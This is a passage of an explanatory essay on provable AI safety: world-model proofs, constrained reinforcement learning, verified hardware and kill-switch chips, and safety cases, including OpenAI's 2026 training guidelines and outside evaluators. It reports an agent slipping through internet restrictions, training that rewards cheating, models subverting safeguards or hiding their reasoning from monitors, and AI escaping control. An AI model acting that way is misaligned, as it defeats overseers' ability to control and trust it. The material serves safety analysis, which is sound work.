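The proof therefore shows only that the force will not exceed 50 newtons if the world matches the model. Engineers need separate evidence that it does. The same paper notes that designers have not yet systematically applied these methods to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and many robots.

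Small doubts about the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that covers *n* steps, with a chance of at most ε that the model is wrong at each one. People should then assign a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ to the system meeting its specification. If ε is one in a million and a robot takes 10,000 steps a day, this lower bound is about 99 per cent for a day but only about 2.6 per cent for a year. The robot may well be much safer than that, since most errors in the model will not hurt anyone, but the proof cannot be used to establish this.

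In robotics, *constrained* reinforcement learning limits harm but doesn't rule it out. It trains a robot to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total of safety violations within a set limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that in a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym, robots trained without such constraints scored well by breaking safety limits, and constrained methods did better. But a limit on the expected total doesn't guarantee that any single action is safe. A robot allowed an average of one violation per 10,000 movements can stay within that limit even if the one violation injures a child. Another method, *shielding*, blocks individual unsafe actions, but according to the survey its guarantees hold only if the model of how the world behaves is valid and enforcement never lapses.

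The specification can also be wrong while the proof is right. A robot that obeys the force rule could still spill boiling soup on someone, because that takes very little force. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from none at all to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". The force rule is near the middle, among handwritten rules for limited properties. One of their examples of possible applications is a household robot whose specification requires that no harm comes to humans, but this requirement is written in ordinary words, which a verifier can't use.

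One way to write broader rules is to use a neural network for concepts that are hard to define, such as "person". The network's perception errors then become part of the specification. If it doesn't recognise a child under a blanket as a person, the robot can lean on her with its full weight and the proof still holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues address one danger of written objectives well by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. A robot that loses a point for every newton of force might seek ever greater control over the kitchen to reduce forces to zero, but a robot that only has to keep forces below 50 newtons has no reason to do so.

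They also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model, saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where the model is less reliable. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This second argument is less convincing, because a machine carrying out one plan needs to predict only that plan's effects, while a proof of safety has to cover every route to harm, including accidents that no person or machine predicted, such as a clumsy robot arm injuring a toddler.

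Their last reply is that any approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that might be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, since a buyer who knows that the guarantee assumes the robot's hand is empty can ask what happens when it picks up a pot. But this is a reason to write the assumptions down, and doesn't show that they are true.

### Proofs down to the hardware

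The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, engineers would verify world models against the basic laws of physics. They would also build machines from simple parts, such as sensors, motors and memory chips, each with a proof that it meets its specification. The guarantees for larger systems would follow from those for their parts.

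A proof about software applies only if the hardware works as specified. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In the dinner robot, a fault in a memory chip could change the governor's limit from 0.25 to 2.5 metres per second, and the force would rise to 500 newtons even though the proof contained no error. Tegmark and Omohundro want parts that are guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering.

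Perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety also depends on facts that physics can't supply, such as whether a molecule is toxic to human cells. A kitchen robot would also need to know where a toddler is standing, which it can't work out from the laws of motion alone. Somebody also has to check that the actual robot matches the one described in the proof, and keep checking as its brakes wear and its cameras get dirty.

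Tegmark and Omohundro also propose narrower targets that would be useful sooner. These include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area, after a set time, or when someone uses a remote kill switch. Proofs about such chips would make an off-switch more dependable. That is more achievable than making an off-switch unnecessary, because the specification has to describe only a chip and a signal, rather than everything that might hurt a person.

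World models may eventually be both learned and verified. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience and build a simpler, symbolic version of it that software can check. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure how far the simpler version differed from the learned one. Measuring this error would help with the arm, because designers could add a safety margin to cover it. The approach is still a research proposal, and the measurement is reliable only for situations like those in which it was made.

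### Safety cases

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can still make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them to developers of the most capable AI systems.

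A safety case for the dinner robot might claim that the robot is acceptably unlikely to press on anyone with more than 50 newtons in an ordinary kitchen. Support for the claim would include the proof about the governor, crash tests using pots of different weights, maintenance records, and evidence that people can stop the arm. A critic could challenge any of these. A safety case is less ambitious than a proof of safety, but it can use evidence about things that nobody knows how to formalise.

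OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, the day it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

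According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the documentation would cover how developers would look for and repair training tasks that reward cheating, test the barriers around a model by having versions of it attack them, and monitor what agents do. They would also record agents' actions in a form that agents can't alter. Each measure addresses something that went wrong in the Hugging Face incident.

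*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes how OpenAI would review a case. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

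OpenAI's case that a run is safe to start therefore depends partly on its ability to halt the run when one of the assumptions proves false. The company had to do this the week before, when it paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recounts the pause in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thought OpenAI's guidelines would be far ahead of existing practice if the company carried them out fully, but he was unsure whether they would be enough.

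The guidelines leave a large gap because they cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or by the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly fills it by describing safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from training to internal use and then to release. It says that OpenAI has now introduced safety cases, and that the company relies heavily on isolating models during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where "alignment" means training a model to act as people intend.

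A company that writes and judges its own safety case may be too easily convinced. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Demanding tests don't bring out subversion.
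- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, people would be able to detect the reasoning.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and daily use is much weaker evidence that it isn't subverting anything. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

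Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in a proposal that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. They want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. They also want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities because, they argue, even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

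They would set the levels mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't confirm when one of its models has reached the level at which a safety case is due.
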